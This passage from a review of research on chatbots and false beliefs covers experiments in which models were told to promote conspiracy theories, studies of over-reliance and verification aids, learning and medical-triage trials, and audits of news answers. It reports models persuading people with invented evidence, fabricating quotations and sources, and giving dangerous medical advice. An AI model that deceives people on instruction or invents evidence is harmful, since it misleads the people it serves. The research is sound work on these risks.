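| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and people who talked to it became more sceptical. The other three models promoted the theory in most conversations and raised belief by more than GPT-4o had. They were also more persuasive when debunking, lowering belief by 17.1 to 25.3 points.

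Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims of those three models and changed people's views the most. This could be a coincidence, since there were only three models and their margins of error overlapped, but it fits the finding that a case can mislead people without many false claims.

The table shows that a capable model could refuse in early 2026, and that most of the leading developers had not built theirs to do so. All four models now have successors, so it doesn't show which developers' current models would refuse. The findings about readers will probably stay relevant for longer, since nothing in these experiments suggests that people are getting better at spotting invented evidence.

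Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Across all four experiments, people who said they trusted AI shifted their views further in whichever direction the model pushed, while frequent users of AI shifted theirs less. People with more education were slightly harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

### What people would post

A false belief affects other people only if the believer acts on it or passes it on. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they would be to share each. No one published the posts, because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories. Five AI models then judged whether each post was for or against the theory. Their verdict matched a human coder's on 87% of a sample of 150 posts.

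Debunking reduced the share of participants who would probably post in favour of their theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would probably post against it by 22.2 points. Promotion had a much smaller effect. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points after a conversation with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly debunked anyway, the share fell by 20.8 points.

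Costello and colleagues found that debunking shifted posts 28 times as much as promotion did across all conversations, including those in which the model refused to promote anything. A fairer comparison includes only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, where the ratio was about three to one.

The asymmetry also appeared among people whose private belief had not moved towards the model's side, so changes in belief can't fully explain it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. For example, a participant's private belief that the moon landing was faked might rise from 50 to 65, and they might still not want to tell colleagues.

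Participants may also have wanted to look sensible to the researchers. Costello and colleagues reply that any pressure to please them would have affected both groups equally. That answers the concern that participants guessed what the researchers wanted to find, but a wish to look sensible would push everyone towards the sceptical post. People also want to look sensible on real social media, though, and other research has found that their stated intentions to share are a reasonable guide to what they actually share.

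If the result holds outside the laboratory, a misleading chatbot would lead people to post fewer false claims than its effect on their private beliefs suggests. This would limit the spread of false beliefs but make them harder to notice and correct, because fewer people would see them.

### Instructed falsehood and hallucination

The models in these experiments misled people because the researchers told them to, so most of their false claims were closer to disinformation than to hallucination. The danger that Costello and colleagues have in mind is a company or propagandist who gives a model such instructions on purpose. (Much of the other research on AI persuasion concerns helpful uses, such as *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, by Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026).)

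The experiments therefore show how far a model can mislead people, but they don't measure how often hallucinations do. The 13.6-point figure could also be too high or too low as an estimate of the damage a single hallucination does. A model instructed to persuade makes a sustained case. Conversations in the first three experiments averaged about 35 claims, of which about 12 were relevant to the theory and specific enough to check. A hallucination may be one wrong date in an otherwise correct answer, with no other claims to support it.

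On the other hand, people usually have some reasons to doubt a conspiracy theory. They have heard of the moon landing, know that most people believe it happened and can think of reasons why faking it would be difficult. Someone who asks a chatbot for the birthday of a little-known researcher has no such background and no reason to doubt the answer. They could go from having no idea to fully accepting a false date, and a study of people who already had mixed feelings can't measure that change.

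The third experiment offers the closest example in this work to ordinary hallucination. When GPT-4o was told to be truthful while arguing against a theory, the fact-checker still rated 4% of its claims as false. The fact-checker was also an AI system, so some of those ratings may be mistaken, but the rest are false statements the model made despite its instructions. On the whole, these conversations still left people better informed.

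### What the designs leave out

Participants had little to lose by being wrong. Believing for ten minutes that the moon landing was faked does no harm, whereas a patient who believes the wrong dose may end up in hospital. Higher stakes might make people read more carefully, but they might also make people more anxious for a clear answer, which a chatbot will usually supply. The participants in Costello's experiments had also agreed to a consent form saying the information might be inaccurate, which may have made them more wary than they would be at home.

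The experiments also last only one conversation, while most people use chatbots over months. Someone who has had 200 good answers from a chatbot judges the next one in light of that experience, which a participant in an online study may not have. Frequent AI users were more resistant to false answers, which suggests that experience could help, perhaps because they have already caught a model making things up. But because people choose how often to use AI, frequent users may differ from others in other ways. To isolate the effect of habit, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and give them false answers at different points.

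Most important for the accuracy paradox, experiments usually give participants a chatbot or a search engine but not both, so those with only a chatbot have to judge an answer by how it sounds. Yazan and colleagues gave participants fact-checking tools, but many still relied on the chatbot. Some participants always checked and others never did. A detection rate measured without a search engine may therefore be about right for people who never check, but it is probably too low for people who always do.

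## Experiments on what makes people check an answer

People can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still follow it when it is wrong. In a literature review summarised by the consultancy Analysis Group (2026), O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey separate three responses that researchers often conflate when they study hallucinated advice to consumers. Scepticism means recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking, verification means checking it against other sources, and reliance means using it in a decision. For example, a warning might make a patient sceptical of a dose without making them check the leaflet in the box. This distinction helps to explain why the same kind of warning works in one experiment and fails in another.

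### How researchers measure over-reliance

Someone who gives the same wrong answer as a model may have reached it independently, so researchers measuring over-reliance need to know what people would have answered without the model. They can compare people who have a model with people who don't, or ask each person to answer before and after seeing the model's advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, took the second approach with 400 Americans. Each participant answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong about half the time on the law school questions. Using only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, the researchers counted how often people followed wrong advice (over-reliance)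 and rejected right advice (under-reliance).

One group saw plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer, with the model's less probable words highlighted in red, or with an argument for the answer but not the answer itself. These are the results for the law school questions:

| Advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
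| With highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| Without the final answer | 37% | 42% |

Suppose people receive 100 pieces of wrong advice and 100 pieces of right advice. At the rates for plain advice, they follow 56 of the wrong ones and reject 34 of the right ones, which makes 90 bad decisions. With highlighting, they follow only 38 of the wrong ones but reject 48 of the right ones, which makes 86. Over-reliance has fallen by about a third, but the total has hardly changed. (The rise in rejected right advice could be due to chance, while the fall in over-reliance probably isn't.)

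Many participants who rejected the model's wrong advice kept a wrong answer of their own, because participants had answered only 36% of the law school questions correctly without help. None of the three aids significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers.

The trade-off gets worse as models improve, because there is more correct advice for people to reject. If only 20 of the 200 pieces of advice were wrong, the same rates would give 72 bad decisions with plain advice and 94 with highlighting. People might react differently to a better model, and some errors matter more than others. A hospital might accept several needless checks of correct doses to catch one wrong dose. But a fall in over-reliance alone does not show that an aid helps.

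### A button for checking

Bo and her colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so anyone who doubted the advice had to judge it by reasoning alone. Liao and Sundar gave people a way to check. Their paper, *Chat but Verify*, published in 2026 in the Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication, reports the Penn State experiment on conversational chatbots that McVerry describes.

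The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each chose a prompt from a list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and it came with no verification aid, a small warning icon, a button that people had to click before continuing, or a button that they could ignore. The buttons let people see whether evidence backed the answer.

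People trusted the more conversational assistant more, which Liao and Sundar attribute to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it.

People who choose to click may be more sceptical to begin with, but the required button makes this less likely to explain the whole effect. A bigger limitation is that every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether the button would also have reassured people about a true answer. Clicking a button is also much easier than finding and reading a medical article, so a smaller share of people probably check under ordinary conditions.

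### General warnings and accuracy figures

The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. On the law school questions, it was the only aid that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed, from 1.17 to 1.62. It had no such effect on the bean-estimation task. Nahar and colleagues' warning also made readers more discerning, while Liao and Sundar's icon did nothing on its own. The wording may explain some of this, since an icon contains no instructions.

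Bo and her colleagues expect people to ignore a permanent disclaimer eventually, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that go off too often.

Telling people how accurate a system is may work better than telling them it can make mistakes. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked people to spot lies in game show transcripts with the help of an AI adviser. People with a poor adviser did worse than they would have alone, but recovered once they learned how accurate it was. A good adviser helped whether or not people knew its accuracy.

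That adviser had only one task, but a chatbot answers questions about everything from recipes to case law. A single accuracy figure for all its answers could lead people to trust its legal answers too much and its recipes too little.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

A warning can also be part of the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, collected in July 2023 and selected so that half were wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers began with an expression of uncertainty, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…"). The table shows how often people answered correctly. The figures are estimates from statistical models, so the last column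 is not an exact average of the other two.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Some with "I'm not sure" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Some with "It's not clear" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

The first-person wording raised accuracy by about nine points compared with plain answers, and almost all of the gain came on questions that the AI got wrong. The impersonal wording had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. People without AI did best. About 93% of their answers drew on their own internet searches, compared with 19% among people who saw plain answers.

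The no-AI group did better partly because of how often the AI was wrong. Plain answers helped people by about 11 points when the AI was right and hurt them by about 32 when it was wrong, so the AI would have needed to be right about 75% of the time for people to do as well as the no-AI group. With the first-person wording, that threshold falls to about 58%. These are rough estimates from eight questions, but they suggest that expressing uncertainty matters most when a model is often wrong.

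The researchers added the expressions at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They may have helped by making people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong but sounded certain, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that saw only plain answers.

Expressing doubt about correct answers can make people less accurate. In the impersonal group, doubt raised participants' accuracy from 32.8% to 48% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right, so overall accuracy barely changed. A model that expressed doubt mainly about its wrong answers would help people more, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models of the time systematically failed to convey their uncertainty.

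Developers may also have a commercial reason to avoid the more effective wording, "I'm not sure". People who saw it were less inclined to use the system (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain answers), while "It's not clear" had no such effect.

### Confidence labels

Some researchers have tried putting the model's confidence in a separate label. Warren, Eser and colleagues tested this in June 2025 with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Each participant saw a screenshot of one answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons combined with cautious or confident wording, or nothing.

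People rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63, even though one wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Answers shown with a high-confidence indicator averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence indicator averaged 3.62. Stated confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect. Showing an indicator often made no difference compared with showing none.

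These were ratings of a screenshot, so they don't show whether a label would lead anyone to check. Warren and colleagues also conducted eight interviews before the experiment, and these suggest that a label could even discourage checking. One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Some interviewees took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate.

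### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting can show people which part of an answer to check. The first experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested how people did without it. Ninety people chose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length, using either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. People with the AI tool took about half as long and did just as well on four routine comparisons. The fifth involved a car for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that comparison, 47% of people with the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with the search engine. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, and people rated the two tools as equally reliable.

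For a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers switched to the older GPT-3, which let them see the probability the model gave to each number. For some participants, they highlighted numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red, and for others they also highlighted the rest in green. On a comparison the model tended to get wrong, participants' accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours.

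Most of the improvement came from people asking follow-up questions. Among those who put the whole comparison into their first query, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question on the difficult comparison, but only 5 of 24 did so on the previous one, where the model was right. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 did so on each comparison.

This is a much better result than Bo and her colleagues got from highlighting, partly because the tasks differed. Spatharioti and colleagues set up the tool so that wrong numbers usually appeared in red and a second query returned the right ones, so people knew which number to doubt and could easily replace it. In the law school questions, an improbable word in an argument was not necessarily a mistake, and participants had nowhere to look it up. A second query may help ordinary users less than it did in the experiment, because a model can repeat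 its error and asking it again does not check the answer against another source.

In an experiment with 4,927 Americans, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that colour highlighting made people trust answers from Google's AI Overviews less, whether it showed high or low confidence. Perhaps any colour coding reminds readers that the answer could be wrong. If so, green highlighting won't reliably reassure people about the parts that are right.

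### Source links

Links can make an answer easier to check, but they also make it look better supported. Li and Aral showed some participants answers with references and links, and varied whether these were valid or were broken, invalid or invented. Links increased people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it, whether or not the links were valid. The increase was larger among people with less education.

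An invented link can only mislead people who don't open it or who ignore what they find. In the experiment with medical questions, Kim and colleagues recorded clicks and asked people what they had based their answers on. Depending on the group, people opened at least one link for 31% to 35% of the AI's answers but said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant said they assumed the answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

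This gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people whether they check answers. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, only 39 said they never verified answers. The true number may be higher if respondents also counted a glance at the sources as verification.

Opening the links seems to help. Warren and her colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which verifying the sources made people better at judging when they could rely on an AI system, although some over-reliance remained. They also cite evidence that people engage more with sources when the interface shows the evidence on the same page, for example in a drop-down panel, instead of sending them to another page. Several of their interviewees wanted to see the exact passage supporting a claim.

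Checking an answer can also mislead people. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) describes earlier research in which people judged news headlines more accurately after looking up related information, and other research in which searches led people to widespread misinformation. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, while traditional web search did not predict accuracy. People chose how to check, so those who consulted another AI may have been better at the task anyway. A second chatbot may also make the same error as the first, which would falsely reassure the user.

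### Thinking before seeing the answer

People might rely less on a model if they had to think for themselves first. Bo and colleagues tested a version of this idea by giving participants the model's reasoning without its conclusion. On the law school questions, this reduced over-reliance more than any other aid, from 56% to 37%, but people also rejected correct advice somewhat more often.

The results were worse for the jars of beans, where participants had to finish a calculation to find out what the model recommended. The share who completely ignored helpful advice rose from 9% to 33%. Some may have preferred their own guess to doing the arithmetic. People also spent much longer on this kind of advice, and many users of a commercial chatbot would probably not tolerate the extra time.

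Participants answered each question before seeing any advice, which is itself a prompt to think. Even so, when the advice was wrong, people who saw plain advice followed it more than half the time. No group saw the advice immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how much answering first helped. On the law school questions, participants gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they made the right choice. People who had just been misled may therefore have seen little reason to check.

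## Experiments on what people know after using a chatbot or a search engine

To find out whether chatbots leave people worse informed, researchers usually assign some people at random to research a question with a chatbot and others to use a search engine or get no help, and then test everyone. They need the comparison to estimate what similar people would believe without a chatbot, since people also get false beliefs from bad websites and half-remembered news stories.

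### Political facts

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,147 people in the UK. The researchers, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, assigned 584 people to use GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model and 563 to use a search engine without AI features. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Before and after their research, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four topics on a seven-point scale. The two topics each person had not researched served as a comparison.

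Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among searchers. Agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 points among chatbot users and 0.10 among searchers. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes on average, two minutes sooner than searchers.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search engines are equally effective, but their data don't quite establish that. They had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 on their statistical scale as negligible, so to show equivalence, the whole plausible range for the true difference would have to fall between −0.05 and 0.05. It ran from −0.09 to 0.13. Research improved knowledge by 0.26 on the same scale, so chatbot users may have learned up to about 30% less than searchers, or considerably more. The trial makes it unlikely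 that chatbots are much worse than search engines, but they could still be modestly worse.

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* included a group with no internet resources. In two nationally representative American samples, one asked about crime rates and the other about vaccine safety, ChatGPT users learned more than this group and did about as well overall as Google users.

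Both results fit the best-known success of this kind of research. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The researchers corrected their data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and the effect is still about 20%.

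The model's claims in such conversations seem mostly accurate. In the later experiments by Costello and colleagues, an automated fact-checker rated as false 4.5% of the claims that the standard GPT-4o made when arguing against a conspiracy theory, even though the model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. However, the comparison group in the 2024 experiments talked to the model about something unrelated, so the result doesn't show whether the conversation was more effective than an hour of reading.

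Most of these models date from 2024, but Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) used the newer GPT-5 mini in *Search or Chat?*. They asked 194 people to list arguments for and against one of four debated proposals, such as banning bottled water or requiring school uniforms, before and after researching it. Chatbot users came up with an average of 2.77 new arguments and searchers with 2.58. Their critical reasoning scores were also nearly identical, at 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4. The researchers had predicted that chatbot users would do worse on both measures.

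This time the chatbot users took longer, about eight minutes compared with five and a half. The trial was too small to detect a slight difference in learning, and most people already know the main arguments about school uniforms.

### Obscure facts

Much has been written about immigration, vaccines and bottled water. Models make more mistakes about obscure facts, and a trial on popular topics would miss those mistakes.

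Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) tested both kinds of fact in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*. They asked 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to complete eight tasks about finding health services using either Google or the free version of Microsoft Copilot, which searches the web before answering. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google, but the results varied by task.

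| Task | Copilot | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Name the service that handles aged care applications | 84% | 58% |
| List conditions for a mobility allowance (out of 6) | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| Give a correct helpline number | 64% | 79% |
| Find a nearby mental health centre | 53% | 69% |

Copilot users did better on the rules of national programmes, which many websites explain. They seemed to do worse when they needed one exact phone number or a local address, though both differences could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favoured Copilot. Simmich and colleagues gave points for correct information but did not deduct any for errors, and Copilot users' answers were typically more than twice as long. Someone who listed five correct conditions and two invented ones would have scored the same as someone who listed only the correct five.

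### Understanding and memory

People can learn the right facts and still understand them poorly. In *Learning with AI falls short compared to old fashioned web search*, Melumad describes research with Jin Ho Yun in which people learned about a topic from Google or ChatGPT and then wrote advice for a friend. Across seven experiments with 10,462 participants, people who learned from AI summaries wrote sparser and less original advice, and other people were less likely to follow it.

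Hallucinations can't explain the whole difference, because some of the tests supplied identical facts in both formats, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. Dataconomy describes another test in which everyone used Google, with either its AI Overview or the ordinary list of links. The summaries still produced shallower knowledge. This is the closest experimental support so far for the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that people lose something when they receive a finished answer, even when the answer is true.

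It is less clear how much they lose, because some of the evidence is participants' own reports of how deeply they learned. People who used AI also felt less invested in their advice, so they may have written down less than they knew. Yu and colleagues also asked for written arguments and found no difference, so the kind of test can't explain all the disagreement between these studies. Topic familiarity and sample size probably matter too.

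Longer studies give some reason to think that how people search affects what they learn. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition, with either ChatGPT or Google without its AI summaries. On the final test, the ChatGPT group scored 11.62 on average and the Google group 12.86. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished.

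The clearest gap was on a question about interpreting a nutrition label. Before the study, 64% of the ChatGPT group and 62% of the Google group answered it correctly. Afterwards, 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group did. The researchers tested each multiple-choice question separately, which makes a chance result more likely, but the participants' diaries suggest an explanation. Some ChatGPT users complained that they never saw a real label. ChatGPT also tended to produce finished meal plans and shopping lists when people asked about principles, so users got less practice applying the principles themselves.

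The diaries are also relevant to the accuracy paradox. People described checking information against another source in 27 of 140 entries about Google, but in only 3 of 98 about ChatGPT. They chose sources for their credibility in 43 of the Google entries and none of the ChatGPT entries.

A tool can also improve people's performance while they use it but leave them with little knowledge afterwards. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students with GPT-4.5 performed better on their programming work but retained less than students who could use only a conventional search engine. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, found a similar trade-off in fact-checking. They asked 961 participants to judge whether claims were true. One group received a verdict from an AI tool, a second used the tool to explore the evidence without a verdict, a third searched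 for evidence themselves, and a fourth read unrelated news.

The groups with AI help improved the most at first. Ten days later, the researchers took the tool away and showed everyone new claims. People who had used AI did no better than those who had read unrelated news, while those who had done their own searching kept a large advantage. Part of that advantage may reflect differences in who took part, because the researchers added the self-search group in a later phase instead of randomly assigning people to it alongside the other groups. The comparison between AI help and unrelated news doesn't have this problem. It suggests that people learned little about how to check a claim by watching an AI do it.

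### Medical decisions

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and users could ask about it in general terms, but a patient has to describe a problem without knowing which details matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios in which the participant had symptoms of conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia or a bleed around the brain. Participants had to choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

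When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that people using the models had, which puts its success rate at a little under half. No group did significantly better than another at choosing a course of action, and most people chose wrongly.

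The transcripts show where the knowledge was lost. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss came from incomplete descriptions and from models misinterpreting what people wrote. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second loss came when people chose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. In people's final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

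Doctors avoid much of the first loss by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's vague complaint and a description that a clinician could use the "preformulation gap". Medical benchmarks usually skip this step by supplying a ready-made case. Using a model as the patient doesn't solve the problem either. In Bean and colleagues' study, patients simulated by GPT-4o named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

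All three models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but higher scores on ready-made cases won't show whether they do, since the 2024 models were already very good at naming conditions from a full description. Choosing the right level of care is harder even with all the facts, and the 2024 models on their own chose correctly 56.3% of the time. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, which recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. That test had no human users, so patients' poor descriptions of their symptoms can't explain all the errors.

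### Average gains and rare serious errors

The UK AI Security Institute's own summary of the political trial, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is that "chatbots left people better informed, not worse". That is a fair description of the average, but a group can know more on average while a few of its members are badly misled. Suppose 100 people take a ten-question health test before and after using a chatbot. Ninety-nine gain a point. The other loses five points, comes away convinced that their stroke is a migraine, and doesn't call an ambulance. The group's average score still rises by 0.94 points.

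Trials of this size are also unlikely to catch rare errors. If a chatbot seriously misleads one user in 1,000, there is a 56% chance that it would seriously mislead none of the 584 chatbot users in the political trial. Even if the researchers had looked for such cases and found none, the true rate could have been as high as about one in 200. If ten million people each asked one question, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean that 10,000 of them were seriously misled.

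Researchers can learn more about these errors by choosing situations in which a mistake would be dangerous. In the medical trial, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, and the New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints the replies. One person wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. It suggested migraine or tension headache to the other and advised them to rest in a dark room and consider painkillers, advice that could kill a real patient who followed it.

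People who use search engines also make dangerous mistakes, so even these cases need a comparison group. Bean and colleagues found that the control group was 1.57 times as likely as chatbot users to name a serious condition that doctors would want to rule out. But people in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended, and chatbot users were no more likely to do so than the control group.

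## Audits of chatbot answers about news and public affairs

A trial measures what people know after using a chatbot, but it may need hundreds of participants to cover a few topics. An audit checks the chatbot's answers directly, without participants. Auditors put a set of questions to several chatbots and have experts grade the answers against an outside standard, such as a news report or a fact-check.

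News questions are hard for chatbots because the right answer can change overnight. In late May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died on 21 April. Microsoft's Copilot gave the Dutch broadcaster NOS the same answer, though it also correctly gave the date of his death. Both examples come from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the larger of two audits by public broadcasters.

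### The broadcasters' audits

*Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025) describes a smaller audit that the BBC had carried out on its own. In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. According to Owen (2025), it opened its website to the four assistants and asked them to use its articles where possible, and journalists who were experts in the topics graded the answers. The journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers. Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19% introduced factual errors. *Issues with over half the answers from AI assistants* (Advanced Television, 2025) reports that 13% of the quotations from BBC articles had altered wording or did not appear in the article.

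The BBC carried out the larger audit with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 questions selected from ones audiences had asked, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025.

Journalists graded 2,709 answers on five criteria: accuracy (including of quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing (adding a slant that the source didn't have) and context. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and some had several. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy (20%), missing context (14%) and confusion of opinion with fact (6%).

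| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers, so Gemini's facts were about as accurate as the others'. Gemini looks far less reliable because of its sourcing. The graders found false or uncheckable claims about sources in 54% of its answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible, because each broadcaster began its questions with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". In one answer to the American broadcaster NPR, Gemini said it had drawn on NPR's reporting but listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR. People who don't ask for a particular broadcaster might see fewer such claims. But 42% of Gemini's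 answers gave no link to any specific page, which would be a problem for any user.

The graders also had to judge what counted as a "significant issue", and they worked for organisations with an interest in the result. The EBU and the BBC use the findings to argue for regulation and for more control over how AI companies use their material. The many examples they print are strong evidence that the faults are real, but other graders might have set a different threshold between "some issues" and "significant issues".

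The best evidence of change comes from comparing the BBC's own answers in the two rounds, 362 in the first and 237 in the second. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue from 31% to 25%. The fall in accuracy issues is small enough to be due to chance. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity between the rounds, which may have hidden some improvement.

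The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. It was still using the 2025 results in July, when it called for stricter rules at a United Nations event, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, so the results describe models that are now several generations old. The older BBC figure was also still being cited. In June, Stokel-Walker wrote in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (2026) that more than half of chatbots' answers about the news "contained significant errors". Those answers were then 18 months old, and the BBC had counted issues of all kinds, including poor sourcing.

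### Missing sources, old facts and invented quotations

The issues found in chatbot answers differ greatly, and calling them all errors hides this. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave many numbers that were in neither of its two sources. The numbers may have been right, but a reader couldn't check them. The answer about Pope Francis had been true a few weeks earlier, and anyone who believed it would probably soon learn otherwise. Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham was worse. It included two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere, one of them attributed to the city council, and it changed the wording of a third.

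Suppose one chatbot gives 100 true answers but omits the sources for 40 of them, while another cites its sources correctly in all 100 answers but invents a quotation in 20. If an auditor counts all faults together, the chatbot that invents quotations has the lower fault rate, 20% against 40%. The combined rate is also a poor guide to fixing the faults, because different faults need different remedies. More recent search results would help with outdated answers, such as those about the Pope, while a developer could catch many invented quotations by searching the cited article for the exact words.

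The percentages also have different denominators. The EBU and the BBC report significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, which is about 126 answers, or just under 5% of the full set.

In a May 2026 audit, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. The headline figure is much higher because it combines all three kinds of failure. Across all topics, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* puts the share of answers with a factual error at about 30%, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. Claude had the best average score for the quality of its sources, yet 41% of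 its answers contained an error, so a reader who judges an answer by its list of sources could easily be misled.

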